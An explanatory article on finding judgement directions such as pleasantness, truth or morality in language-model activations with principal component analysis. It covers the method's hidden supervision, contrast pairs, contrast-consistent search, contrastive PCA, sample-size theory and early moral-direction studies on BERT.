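# Finding a judgement direction in a language model's activations by principal component analysis, and what it tracks

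## Hidden states, principal components and what "without labels" means

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that finds the directions along which a set of measurements varies most. Researchers have applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They run a collection of texts through a model, record the numbers it computes for each text, and look for the direction along which those numbers vary most. Although this search uses no human ratings, the texts sometimes line up along the direction much as people would rank them, with pleasant events towards one end and painful ones towards the other, or true statements at one end and false ones at the other. A judgement direction is one along which the positions of texts agree with people's ratings of some judged property, such as quality, pleasantness or truth.

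The usual way to find a judgement direction is with a supervised probe, a linear classifier fitted to the model's activations using human labels. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) names supervised probes and PCA as the two options in practical use. Doing without labels is most appealing where people judge badly. Burns, Ye and colleagues pointed out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) that training a model to produce text that humans rate highly may teach it errors the raters cannot detect. More labels from the same raters would not expose those errors. *Representation Engineering* (2023) gives a related reason, that unlabelled examples carry no annotation bias. Both reasons depend on the method avoiding human judgement, which it does less than the word "unsupervised" suggests.

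### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each of which updates every vector using information from other tokens in the text. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. It typically contains a few hundred to several thousand numbers, depending on the model.

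PCA needs one vector per text, so the researcher has to choose a token and a layer. The usual choice of token is the last one, because in a model that processes text from left to right, only its hidden state can reflect the whole text. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, describes this state as an internal summary of the text so far, recorded once the sentence is complete. Burns and colleagues used the last token at the last layer for simplicity. Other studies use middle layers, and the choice can change the result considerably.

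Once the token and layer are fixed, each text corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the hidden state. A thousand texts form a cloud of a thousand points, and PCA describes the shape of that cloud.

### Principal component analysis, step by step

*A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) introduces the method with the example of a ball bouncing on a spring. Three cameras film the ball, each recording two coordinates, so every frame yields six numbers. But the ball moves along a single line, which PCA recovers from the recorded coordinates without information about the cameras' positions. The calculation for hidden states is as follows.

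1. Collect one hidden state per text: h₁, h₂, …, hₙ.
2. Compute their mean μ and subtract it from each, which gives xᵢ = hᵢ − μ. The cloud now sits around the origin.
3. Form the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together.
4. Find the unit vector v along which the points have the greatest variance. The variance along any unit vector v is vᵀCv, and the vector that maximises it is the top eigenvector of C, the one that satisfies Cv = λv with the largest λ. This vector is the first principal component, or PC1, and λ is the variance along it.
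5. Project each text onto v by taking the dot product sᵢ = v · xᵢ. The number sᵢ, the projection, is the text's score.

Many papers use the singular value decomposition instead, which gives the same components without forming C.

None of these steps uses information about quality, truth or pleasantness. PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, and reading meaning into PC1 assumes that large variance marks important structure. Shlens calls this assumption strong and sometimes incorrect. For example, if a set of texts differs mainly in length, and length affects the hidden states more than pleasantness does, PC1 will mostly track length.

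### Four texts in two dimensions

Suppose a model's hidden states had only two numbers each, and four short texts produced the values below. The last column gives invented pleasantness ratings out of ten.

| Text | Hidden state | Minus the mean | Projection on PC1 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. I broke my wrist. | (1, 3) | (−7, −1) | −6.7 | 1 |
| B. My train came on time. | (7, 1) | (−1, −3) | −2.2 | 6 |
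| C. The soup had gone cold. | (11, 3) | (3, −1) | 2.2 | 4 |
| D. My sister got the job. | (13, 9) | (5, 5) | 6.7 | 9 |

The mean is (8, 4). The first coordinate has variance (49 + 1 + 9 + 25)/4 = 21, the second has variance (1 + 9 + 1 + 25)/4 = 9, and their covariance is (7 + 3 − 3 + 25)/4 = 8. So C has rows (21, 8) and (8, 9). Since C(2, 1) = (50, 25) = 25(2, 1), the vector (2, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 25. The other eigenvector direction is (1, −2), with eigenvalue 5. PC1 therefore points along (2, 1) and accounts for 25/30, or 83%, of the total variance. Scaled to length one, it is roughly (0.89, 0.45). The projections in the table are the dot products of this unit vector with the centred points.

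The projections put the broken wrist lowest and the sister's job highest, as the raters did, but reverse the order of the train and the soup. Whether this counts as good agreement depends on the measure.

### Measures of agreement

Some measures use a yes-or-no label for each text, and others use the ratings themselves. For the values below, a rating of five or more counts as pleasant, and the score predicts "pleasant" when the projection is above zero.

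| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of texts that the score puts on the correct side of the threshold | 50% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision (how many predicted positives are real) and recall (how many real positives the score catches) | 0.50 |
| AUROC | Probability that a random positive text scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance | 0.75 |
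| Pearson correlation | How closely scores and ratings follow a straight line, from −1 to 1 | 0.84 |
| Spearman correlation | The same calculation on ranks, so that only the order matters | 0.80 |

The same four scores look no better than chance when measured by accuracy but strong when measured by correlation. Part of this difference comes from the choice of threshold. Moving the threshold from 0 to −5 raises accuracy to 75% and F1 to 0.80, but doesn't change AUROC or the two correlations, which don't use a threshold.

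Accuracy also misleads when one class is rare. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, trained a classifier to pick out words that refer to a gender by definition, such as "brother" or "businesswoman". Only 218 of their 26,377 words were labelled as gender-specific, so a classifier that never flagged a word would have been right 99.2% of the time. Their classifier was right well over 99% of the time, but its F1 was 0.627.

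### Ten pairs of gendered words

The same paper is the early template for finding a concept with PCA. It predates today's language models and uses word embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector whatever the context. The main embedding had 300 dimensions and was trained on Google News articles. Earlier work had shown that differences between word vectors capture relationships. For example, subtracting "woman" from "man" gives nearly the same vector as subtracting "queen" from "king". Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted one direction for gender, but a single pair of words was not reliable enough, because "man" can also mean humanity or serve as an exclamation, "grandfather" is also a verb, and random variation in word counts adds noise.

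They took ten word pairs, including she–he, woman–man, Mary–John and daughter–son, computed the difference between the two vectors in each pair, and ran PCA on the ten differences. One component explained most of the variance. For comparison, they drew ten random 300-dimensional vectors, repeated this a thousand times, and found that the variance fell gradually from one component to the next. They concluded that the top component captures gender.

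They also had ten crowd workers judge whether each of a set of occupations carried a gender stereotype. The occupations' positions on a gender axis correlated with those judgements (Spearman correlation 0.51). This axis was the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he", not PC1, so the result supports the general idea that directions can match human judgement more than it supports PCA in particular.

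Ten pairs is a small sample, so one or two odd pairs can skew the result. Ten vectors can vary along at most ten directions, so even pure noise gives each component about a tenth of the variance. The pairs are also not independent, since she–he, her–his and herself–himself are forms of the same pronouns. The random baseline rules out the possibility that any ten vectors would have produced a dominant component, but it does not show that another ten pairs would have produced the same one. Small samples remain common with language models. *Representation Engineering* recommends between 5 and 128 examples, and reports that a small fraction of runs do much worse than average because the randomly sampled examples happen to share a superficial feature that PC1 picks up.

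van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, tested how much the first component depends on the way words are paired. They trained new embeddings on several corpora, including 8,888 New York Times articles, and compared matched word pairs with shuffled ones, in which "she" might be paired with "son" instead of "he". Matched pairs almost always gave a dominant first component, while the variance explained by successive components usually declined more smoothly for shuffled pairs. The shuffled gender component still had gendered words at its ends, but it no longer separated male from female. In some cases, however, the shuffled pairs had the stronger first component. A large share of variance is therefore weak evidence that PC1 represents the concept the researcher had in mind.

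### Where people still make the decisions

Only computing the eigenvector is fully unsupervised. People choose the texts, the prompt around them, any pairing of the texts, the token and layer, the threshold and the sign of the direction. Each choice can carry information about the property that PCA is supposed to find by itself.

The dataset probably matters most. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) applied PCA to short scenarios that crowd workers had written and ranked by pleasantness. The two scenarios in one pair differ only in whether somebody eats an apple or a laundry detergent pod. The scenarios vary in pleasantness because people designed them to. Freire and colleagues list the dataset among their forms of supervision, since its makers decided which data points to include. A random sample of web pages would vary much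 more in topic, language and format than in how pleasant the events are.

The prompt can name the property. The standard template in *Representation Engineering* prompts the model to consider the amount of a given concept in a text, and ends just before the model would have to state it. Freire and colleagues compared five templates, ranging from the bare scenario to "How pleasant is the following scenario?". The bare scenario doesn't mention pleasantness, but a researcher who adds the question tells the model what to attend to, and the hidden state at the end of the prompt may then reflect the answer the model is about to give.

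Many studies run PCA on the differences within contrast pairs, in which the same item appears with two opposite answers, so that whatever the two versions share cancels out. Vicidomini points out that the calculation depends only on the sum of the products dᵢdᵢᵀ, where dᵢ is the difference within pair i. Swapping the two members of a pair turns dᵢ into −dᵢ, and (−dᵢ)(−dᵢ)ᵀ equals dᵢdᵢᵀ, so the axis is the same whichever sentence in each pair is labelled true. But whoever wrote the pairs had to know the facts, and the pairing tells the method that two statements differ in truth, though not which one is true. Vicidomini therefore calls the method label-free "up to sign", given the paired design, and avoids calling it unsupervised.

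That argument holds only if the mean is not subtracted from the differences. Suppose three differences all run from false to true and equal (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0). They agree on the first coordinate. Their mean is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), so PC1 points along the second coordinate and the shared direction is lost. There are several ways to avoid this. *VERB* (2021), which presents a tool for inspecting bias in word vectors, notes that differences need no centring. Bolukbasi and colleagues centred each pair on its own midpoint. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random, which keeps the mean close to zero. *Representation Engineering* alternates the signs when the target is a process, such as lying, but not when it is a concept, such as truthfulness.

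How to scale the coordinates is a similar but smaller choice. Freire and colleagues gave every coordinate unit variance before PCA. In the example with four texts, this would rotate PC1 from about 27 to 45 degrees above the horizontal, but the order of the texts would not change.

Trying many layers and keeping the best can inflate the AUROC. Vicidomini measured this effect on 45 pairs of well-known facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 29 layers. Each of 200 runs randomly swapped "true" and "false" within the pairs, repeated the whole procedure, and recorded the best layer's AUROC. Meaningless labels should give 0.5, but the average was 0.588, and one run in twenty reached 0.664 or more. The real labels gave 0.938, so this direction was not due to chance, but an AUROC of 0.6 from a scan of all layers shows very little.

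Setting the threshold also requires labels, unless the researcher fixes it at zero in advance or reports a measure that doesn't need a threshold. When Freire and colleagues used a single component, they used the training labels only to set the threshold and to determine which end of the axis was pleasant.

### The sign takes one bit from outside

If Cv = λv, then C(−v) = λ(−v), so v and −v are both eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue, and the points have the same variance along each. The choice of which one a program returns is arbitrary and depends on the software. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis with the Accord.NET Framework* (2012) notes that different packages can produce results with different signs. In the example, the other sign would put the broken wrist at the top, and would change the Spearman correlation to −0.80 and the AUROC to 0.25.

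More data cannot determine which way the vector should point. Suppose one researcher wants a score for pleasantness and another wants a score for unpleasantness. Any fixed procedure that uses only the same texts and hidden states must produce the same vector for both, and it will be backwards for one of them. Choosing between the two possible directions takes one yes-or-no answer, which is one bit of information.

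For truth, Burns and colleagues note that conjunctions could in principle identify the two sides without labels. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" makes a false statement, so the side where such sentences land should be the false side. The bit then comes from the meaning of "and" instead of from a labelled example. No similar rule is obvious for pleasantness or quality.

In practice, researchers use labels to set the bit. Vicidomini fits a single orientation on the training data. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a majority vote over labelled examples at each layer, which requires one bit per layer. For their main evaluation, Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two possible accuracies on each test set, so no result can fall below 50%, and random guessing on 400 test questions would average about 52%.

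Choosing a direction's sign takes only a few labels when the direction is good. One way is to take a majority vote over five labelled texts. If the direction, with the correct sign, agrees with the raters on 90% of texts, the vote picks that sign about 99% of the time. If it agrees on only 55%, the vote is right about 59% of the time, so the sign is only slightly more reliable than the direction itself.

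## Theory: when the direction of greatest variance is the judged property

Whether PC1 is a judgement direction depends on how much the judged property moves the hidden states compared with everything else that differs between the texts. A simplified model with two features is enough to work out when PCA finds the judged property.

### Two features and one first component

Suppose each text has a judged feature z, equal to +1 if the text is pleasant and −1 if it is unpleasant, and a surface feature s, equal to +1 if the text is long and −1 if it is short. Its centred hidden state is

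x = a·z·u + b·s·w + noise,

where u and w are perpendicular unit vectors, a and b are the strengths of the two features, and the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction.

If half the texts are pleasant, half are long, and length is independent of pleasantness, the variance is a² + σ² along u, b² + σ² along w, and σ² in every direction perpendicular to both. PC1 is therefore u if a exceeds b and w if b exceeds a, with no gradual transition. With a = 2.9 and b = 3, pleasantness affects the hidden states almost as strongly as length does, but PC1 is exactly w. Projections onto PC1 then give no information about pleasantness, which is all in the second component, PC2.

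In real datasets the features usually correlate. Take a = 2, b = 3 and a correlation of 0.5, which means that z and s agree in 75% of texts. Within the plane of u and w, the covariance matrix has rows (4, 3) and (3, 9), since 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3. (The noise adds the same amount in every direction, so it doesn't rotate the eigenvectors.) The top eigenvalue is about 10.4, and its eigenvector is about (0.42, 0.91). Ignoring noise, a text's score on PC1 is 0.85z + 2.72s, which gives these values:

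| Text | Share of texts | Score on PC1 | Score on PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, long | 37.5% | 3.57 | 0.54 |
| Unpleasant, long | 12.5% | 1.87 | −3.08 |
| Pleasant, short | 12.5% | −1.87 | 3.08 |
| Unpleasant, short | 37.5% | −3.57 | −0.54 |

The sign of the PC1 score follows length for every text. It also matches pleasantness for 75% of texts, because length and pleasantness agree in that share of them. The AUROC for pleasantness is higher, at 0.94, because pleasant texts score above unpleasant ones of the same length. A researcher who saw only these figures could easily conclude that the direction detects pleasantness, when it mainly detects length. On new texts in which length and pleasantness are unrelated, the same direction would classify pleasantness with 50% accuracy.

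The sign of the PC2 score follows pleasantness for every text, so a poor result from PC1 is weak evidence that a model doesn't represent the judged property.

The model also assumes that u and w are perpendicular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, objects that PCA forces its components to be perpendicular, while features often overlap. The effect can be mild. If a = 3 and b = 2, the features are uncorrelated, and u and w are 60 degrees apart, PC1 tilts about 13 degrees from u towards w, and the sign of its score still follows pleasantness. The review also objects that much of the interesting information in hidden states depends on context, which variance alone can't capture. This objection is harder to answer, because a property that moves the hidden state one way in film reviews and another way in news reports has no single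 direction for PCA to find.

### Class balance

The strengths a and b belong to the language model, but the variances also depend on the mix of texts. If a share p of the texts has z = +1, the mean of z is 2p − 1 and the mean of z² is 1, so its variance is

1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p).

This equals 1 for an even split, 0.36 for a 90/10 split and about 0.04 for a 99/1 split. Suppose the judged feature, pleasantness, has strength 3 and the surface feature, length, has strength 2. With even splits the variances are 9 and 4, and PC1 is the judged direction. If 90% of the texts are pleasant and length remains evenly split, the judged feature's variance falls to 9 × 0.36 = 3.24, below the surface feature's 4, and PC1 becomes the length direction. The switch occurs when about 87% of the texts are pleasant.

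The language model is the same in both cases. Two researchers using the same model, layer and prompt could get different first components just because one of them collected more unpleasant texts. A researcher who knows length is a problem can choose texts of equal length, which reduces the variance of length to zero however large b is.

### What contrast pairs cancel

Contrast pairs apply the same idea to everything at once. Instead of matching texts on length, topic and whatever else might matter, the researcher compares each text with a near copy of itself. Burns and colleagues took questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and gave each one to the model twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". In a simple model, the two hidden states are

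h⁺ = c + m⁺ + a·t·u and h⁻ = c + m⁻ − a·t·u.

Here c is the effect of the question, including its topic, length and wording. The vectors m⁺ and m⁻ are the effects of the words "Yes" and "No". The number t is +1 if "Yes" is correct and −1 if "No" is correct, and u is now the direction for truth. The difference is

h⁺ − h⁻ = (m⁺ − m⁻) + 2a·t·u.

Subtraction removes c, however large it is. The effect of the answer word remains, but it is the same for every pair. Burns and colleagues remove it by subtracting the mean of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and the mean of all the "No" states from each "No" state. If "Yes" is correct for half the questions, t averages zero, and only 2a·t·u is left in each difference.

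They balanced the labels in their datasets. This matters because if "Yes" were correct for 90% of the questions, centring would also remove most of the truth signal, leaving 36% of its variance.

Centring helps in this design, but it hurts when every difference runs from false to true, as the earlier example with three differences showed. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers the extreme case in which all the differences are the same vector. Their mean is that vector, but PC1 is undefined because the differences have no variance. *HeadEdit* (2026) measures a partial loss of this kind on data about models' use of external tools. The first eight centred components captured 79.6% of the mean direction in a Gemma model and 62.1% in a Qwen model, but only 43.0% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

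As Vicidomini notes, a pair's weight in the calculation is proportional to the squared length of its difference, so a few pairs with unusually large differences can shift PC1 towards their own directions unless the researcher rescales them.

Subtraction cancels only what the two versions share. If another property also flips between them, with strength b, it contributes 2b to the differences just as truth contributes 2a, and the direction of greatest variance may again track that property instead of truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) raises this objection to the method of Burns and colleagues, arguing that centring removes the most salient difference, the wording of the answer, but that the next most salient one need not be the model's knowledge.

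### Contrast-consistent search

PCA was not the main method in that paper. Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which fits a linear probe without labels. The probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a centred hidden state and converts it to a probability that the statement is true. Call the probabilities for the two versions p⁺ and p⁻. CCS looks for weights that minimise the average over all pairs of

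(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always output 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises such outputs. The total loss is 0 + 0.25 for two probabilities of 0.5, and 0 + 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Burns and colleagues ran the search ten times from different starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that requires no labels.

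For comparison, they ran PCA on the centred differences and classified each pair by the sign of its projection on PC1. They tested the methods on ten datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment, topic classification and commonsense reasoning. They also tested six models, but the averages below leave out one of them, T0, because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Needs labels | Mean accuracy |
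|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, adjusted to be half "Yes" and half "No" | No | 67.2% |
| PC1 of the differences | No | 70.1% |
| CCS | No | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression, a supervised probe | Yes | 83.7% |

An earlier version of the paper gave 69.2% for PCA. The gap between PCA and CCS is small with either figure. The exception is T0, where CCS scored 77.6% and PCA 65.3%. PCA was ahead on one model, RoBERTa (65.7% against 62.1%). *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) cites the overall comparison as a sign that the contrast pairs account for much of the performance and that the consistency loss may not be very important. The supervised probe's lead is much larger, so the hidden states contain much information about the right answer that neither unsupervised method recovers.

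### Confidence and consistency inside the variance

It may seem odd that PCA, which has no term for logical consistency, does nearly as well as a method designed around it. The explanation is a standard identity. Let X be the projection of the "Yes" version on some direction, and Y the projection of the "No" version. Then

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y).

Separate centring makes both means zero, so the right-hand side equals E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term, −2E[XY], is large and positive when the two scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PC1 of the differences is the direction that maximises this sum, which increases with both confidence and consistency.

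The research group EleutherAI gave the same argument in matrix form in 2024, when describing a method called VINC-S. The covariance matrix of the differences equals the sum of the two sets' covariance matrices minus the two cross-covariance matrices between them. The group concluded that PCA on contrast pairs is better justified than it first appears.

But the two parts count equally, and a direction can have the greatest variance because of the first part alone. Suppose there are three directions. The first tracks truth, and the two versions always get opposite scores along it, 1 and −1. The second tracks topic, and both versions get the same score along it, either 1.5 or −1.5. Along the third, each version gets 1.5 or −1.5 independently of the other, as might happen if the direction responded to irregular details of how the answers fit the questions.

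| Direction | Var(X) + Var(Y) | −2Cov(X, Y) | Var(X − Y) | Var(X − Y) divided by Var(X) + Var(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Topic | 4.5 | −4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Irregular details | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 1 |

The pairs remove topic completely. But PCA returns the direction of the irregular details rather than truth, because the details have a variance of 4.5 and truth has a variance of 4, although the two scores along the returned direction are unrelated.

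### Relative instead of absolute variance

CCS also tends to find directions of high variance. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each of CCS's two loss terms in turn, using hidden states from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b and 30 random starting points. On a dataset of statements about which country a city is in, accuracy was 99% with full CCS, 98% with only the confidence loss, and 70% with only the consistency loss. On Amazon reviews, the accuracies were 93%, 94% and 67%, respectively.

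If the confidence loss served only to rule out the answer "always 0.5", another way of ruling it out should have worked as well. Schouten and Bloem tried fixing the length of the weight vector, so that it could not shrink to zero, and removing the directions along which the training data did not vary. With the consistency loss alone, accuracy stayed between 58% and 77% on the five datasets.

They explain that a probability near 0 or 1 requires a projection far from zero. For a weight vector of fixed length, large projections occur only along directions in which the hidden states vary a lot, which are the top principal components. They checked this on a dataset of film reviews. With only the confidence loss, the weight vectors had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with PC1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). With only the consistency loss, the vectors had almost no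 overlap with the leading components.

The consistency loss has to be combined with the confidence loss because it measures consistency in absolute terms. Along a direction in which the hidden states barely vary, every probability is close to 0.5, so every pair adds up to about one even if the direction represents nothing. The confidence loss corrects for this by favouring high variance in general, but that is wrong when the judged property is not especially salient. Schouten and Bloem argue that the search should instead compare the variance of the differences within pairs with the variance of the individual hidden states along the same direction.

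They propose two ways to do this. Both have exact eigenvector solutions, so neither depends on a random start. Difference-relative contrast subtracts the variance of the individual states from that of the differences, which leaves −2Cov(X, Y), the consistency part of the identity. Ratio-relative contrast divides the variance of the differences by that of the individual states, which gives the last column of the table above. Both rank truth above the irregular details. When two properties flip perfectly within the pairs, the subtraction ranks the stronger one higher, but the ratio is 2 for both.

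In their tests, both versions matched CCS wherever CCS was reliable, with 94% accuracy on Amazon reviews, for example. PCA also did in most cases, but it did much worse on three datasets when the hidden states came from the final full stop. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, CCS ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the starting point, while PCA scored 77%, the subtraction 82% and the ratio 73%. So relative variance is a better-founded criterion, but it doesn't always produce a more accurate probe.

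A more practical benefit is that the eigenvalues show whether the pairs isolate a single property. One large eigenvalue followed by much smaller ones suggests that they do. In COPA, a dataset in which the model chooses the likelier cause or effect of an event, the first two eigenvalues both stood out. The top eigenvector predicted the right answer no better than chance. Schouten and Bloem examined the texts with the most extreme scores and found that it tracked sentiment. In an item about a host who served dinner, for example, it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The second eigenvector predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy. This matches the two-feature model, with sentiment as the stronger feature. Relative variance cannot help here because sentiment also flips within many of the pairs.

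EleutherAI's experiments complicate the case for keeping only the consistency part. The group varied the weights on variance, consistency, agreement between paraphrases, and labels. Its test models, from a benchmark called Quirky Models, answer truthfully when the prompt mentions "Alice" and make systematic errors when it mentions "Bob". The group fitted each direction on easy questions with Alice and tested it on hard ones with Bob. Variance proved important, although the group had suspected it was an unprincipled criterion, and the consistency term lowered performance when averaged over all layers. The effects were small, with an AUROC of 0.648 for the best settings and 0.611 for the equal mix that corresponds to PCA on differences. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Schouten and Bloem tested on more data of the same kind, while EleutherAI tested transfer to a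 context in which the model answers wrongly. Together, they suggest that the best weighting depends on what the direction is used for.

### Subtracting a background

Contrast pairs require a near copy of each text. Contrastive PCA requires only a second collection of texts that varies in the unwanted ways. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, compute one covariance matrix for the target data and another for this background, and take the top eigenvector of

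C_target − αC_background.

The parameter α sets how heavily the method penalises background variance. At α = 0 the method is ordinary PCA, and as α grows it avoids every direction in which the background varies.

Their demonstration used 5,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones over photographs of grass. The first two principal components mostly reflected the grass, and the zeros and ones overlapped. With other photographs of grass as the background and α = 2, the digits formed two separate clusters. Pictures of bikes or sky worked about as well as grass, which suggests that the background only needs to roughly match the unwanted variation.

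In the two-feature model with a = 2 and b = 3, suppose the background texts vary in length exactly as the target texts do but are all equally pleasant. If length and pleasantness are uncorrelated in the target texts, the remaining variances, ignoring noise, are 4 for pleasantness and 9(1 − α) for length. Pleasantness therefore becomes the top component once α exceeds 5/9 (about 0.56). In the correlated case, setting α = 1 changes the top eigenvector from (0.42, 0.91) to (0.88, 0.47), and every text's score then has the same sign as its pleasantness.

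Such a background is hard to find because somebody has to judge which texts are equally pleasant, and the method was meant to avoid human judgements of that kind. If the background texts vary in pleasantness as much as the target texts do, the subtraction reduces both features in proportion, so their order stays the same.

The value of α is also a choice. Abid and colleagues start with 40 values between 0.1 and 1,000, group those that give similar results, and show the user one plot per group. The review *Contrastive Dimension Reduction* (2025) describes a later variant that does not need α because it maximises the ratio of target to background variance, much as ratio-relative contrast does for pairs.

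*Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) compares PCA with contrastive PCA on hidden states from a LLaMA model, measuring how much nuisance variation the chosen directions carry. Across the five layers tested, the measure ranged from 0.56 to 0.97 for PCA and from 0.02 to 0.07 for contrastive PCA. The subtraction in contrastive PCA removes nuisance variation, but a direction free of it doesn't necessarily track any particular judgement.

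### Too few texts

The calculations so far treat the covariance matrix as known. In practice, the researcher estimates it from the hidden states of n texts, each a list of p numbers, and p is often much larger than n. Statisticians study this problem with the spiked covariance model. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes each data point in this model as a random multiple of one fixed vector plus noise that is equally strong in all directions. This is the two-feature model without the surface feature, so noise is the only other source of variance.

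Let r = a²/σ² be the variance that the judged feature adds, relative to the noise, and let γ = p/n. Feldman, Misiakiewicz and Romanov (2024), in *Sparse PCA*, review the main result, which holds as n and p both become large. PC1 contains information about the true direction u only if

r > √γ.

Above this threshold, the squared cosine of the angle between PC1 and u approaches

(1 − γ/r²) / (1 + γ/r).

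Below the threshold, the squared cosine approaches zero, so PC1 becomes nearly perpendicular to the direction it is meant to estimate. Statisticians call this change the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Rearranging the condition for exceeding the threshold gives n > p/r².

If hidden states have 4,096 numbers, a = 2 and σ = 1, then r = 4, and PCA needs more than 4,096/16 = 256 texts to recover any of the direction. The table shows the expected accuracy on new texts, assuming the sign is right. The last column is for a simple supervised alternative, the mean hidden state of the pleasant texts minus that of the unpleasant ones.

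| Texts | Cosine between PC1 and u | Accuracy of PC1 | Accuracy with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 72% |
| 256 | 0 | 50% | 81% |
| 512 | 0.41 | 79% | 88% |
| 1,024 | 0.61 | 89% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 0.87 | 96% | 96% |

Labels make the largest difference when texts are scarce, and with several thousand texts they hardly matter.

PCA returns a first component even when the data are pure noise. With 100 texts of such data, the variance along PC1 would appear to be about 55 times the true variance in any direction. Below the threshold, a cleverer unsupervised method would not help either if u is equally likely to point anywhere. Feldman and colleagues show that other methods can succeed there if u is sparse, with at most about √n nonzero coordinates. For 100 texts that would be roughly ten coordinates out of 4,096, and there is no obvious reason for a language model to store pleasantness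 in so few.

Contrast pairs reduce the number of examples needed. Subtraction doubles the signal, which quadruples its variance, but only doubles the variance of independent noise. In the example, r therefore rises from 4 to 8, and the minimum falls to 64 pairs. *Representation Engineering* recommends 5 to 128 examples, a range that would extend both below and above that minimum.

Contrastive methods can also fail when there are few texts. Wu, Sun and Yang, in *PCA++*, study pairs that share a signal but have independent backgrounds. With unlimited data, the backgrounds would average out and the covariance between the two members of a pair would reveal the signal. With limited data, a strong enough background can make the estimated direction useless. Constraining the overall variance, which leads to a ratio like that of Schouten and Bloem, makes it possible to recover the signal even when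 the background is very strong. But a ratio can mislead if there are fewer hidden states than dimensions, because some direction will then usually give every pair exactly opposite scores, whatever the texts are about. The researcher therefore has to reduce the number of dimensions first.

These numbers are only a rough guide, because the noise in real hidden states is stronger in some directions than in others. *Asymptotics of ultra-high-dimensional generalized spiked sample covariance matrix* (2026) extends the theory to uneven noise and to cases where p grows faster than n. If most of the variance lies in a few hundred directions, far fewer texts may be enough. Burns and colleagues found that CCS sometimes did well with a single contrast pair, though results varied widely between datasets. Where it did well, truth must have been much stronger relative to the noise than in the example, or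 the noise must have occupied far fewer dimensions.

Using more texts eventually solves the sampling problem, because the threshold disappears as p/n approaches zero (*Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*, 2026), but it doesn't change a or b. If length affects the hidden states more than pleasantness does, more texts with the same mix of lengths will only make the estimate of the length direction more precise.

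## Correlation studies on moral norms and pleasantness

Early tests of PCA on language models used actions or scenarios that people had rated, and compared each text's position along PC1 with its ratings. The first tests, in 2019, were on moral norms, and tests on pleasantness followed in 2023.

### A moral direction in BERT

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for a direction that runs from things people should do to things they should not. They used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They based their approach on the gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which came from differences within pairs such as "he" and "she". Actions don't have natural opposites like these, so Schramowski and colleagues ran PCA on the actions themselves.

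They chose the verbs using an earlier method, which ranked verbs by whether the vector for a question such as "Should I kill?" was closer to the vector for "Yes, you should" or for "No, you should not". They took verbs from both ends of the ranking and added some neutral ones. The final list of 64 has 24 mostly positive verbs, such as "hug" and "thank", 24 negative ones, such as "murder" and "slander", and 16 others, such as "eat" and "travel". They put each verb into ten questions, including "Should I …?" and "Is it polite to …?", and averaged the ten vectors. The vectors came from Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT trained further so that its vectors represent the meaning of whole sentences.

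PC1 accounted for 25.64% of the variance. The human scores came from 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 online workers from ten countries, who answered yes or no to questions about actions, many of which included context, such as "kill time". Each action's score was its share of "yes" answers, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PC1 correlated with the students' scores at 0.78 and with the online workers' scores at 0.79. PC2 and PC3 had almost no correlation with the human scores (0.03 and −0.01).

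| Action | PC1 score | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
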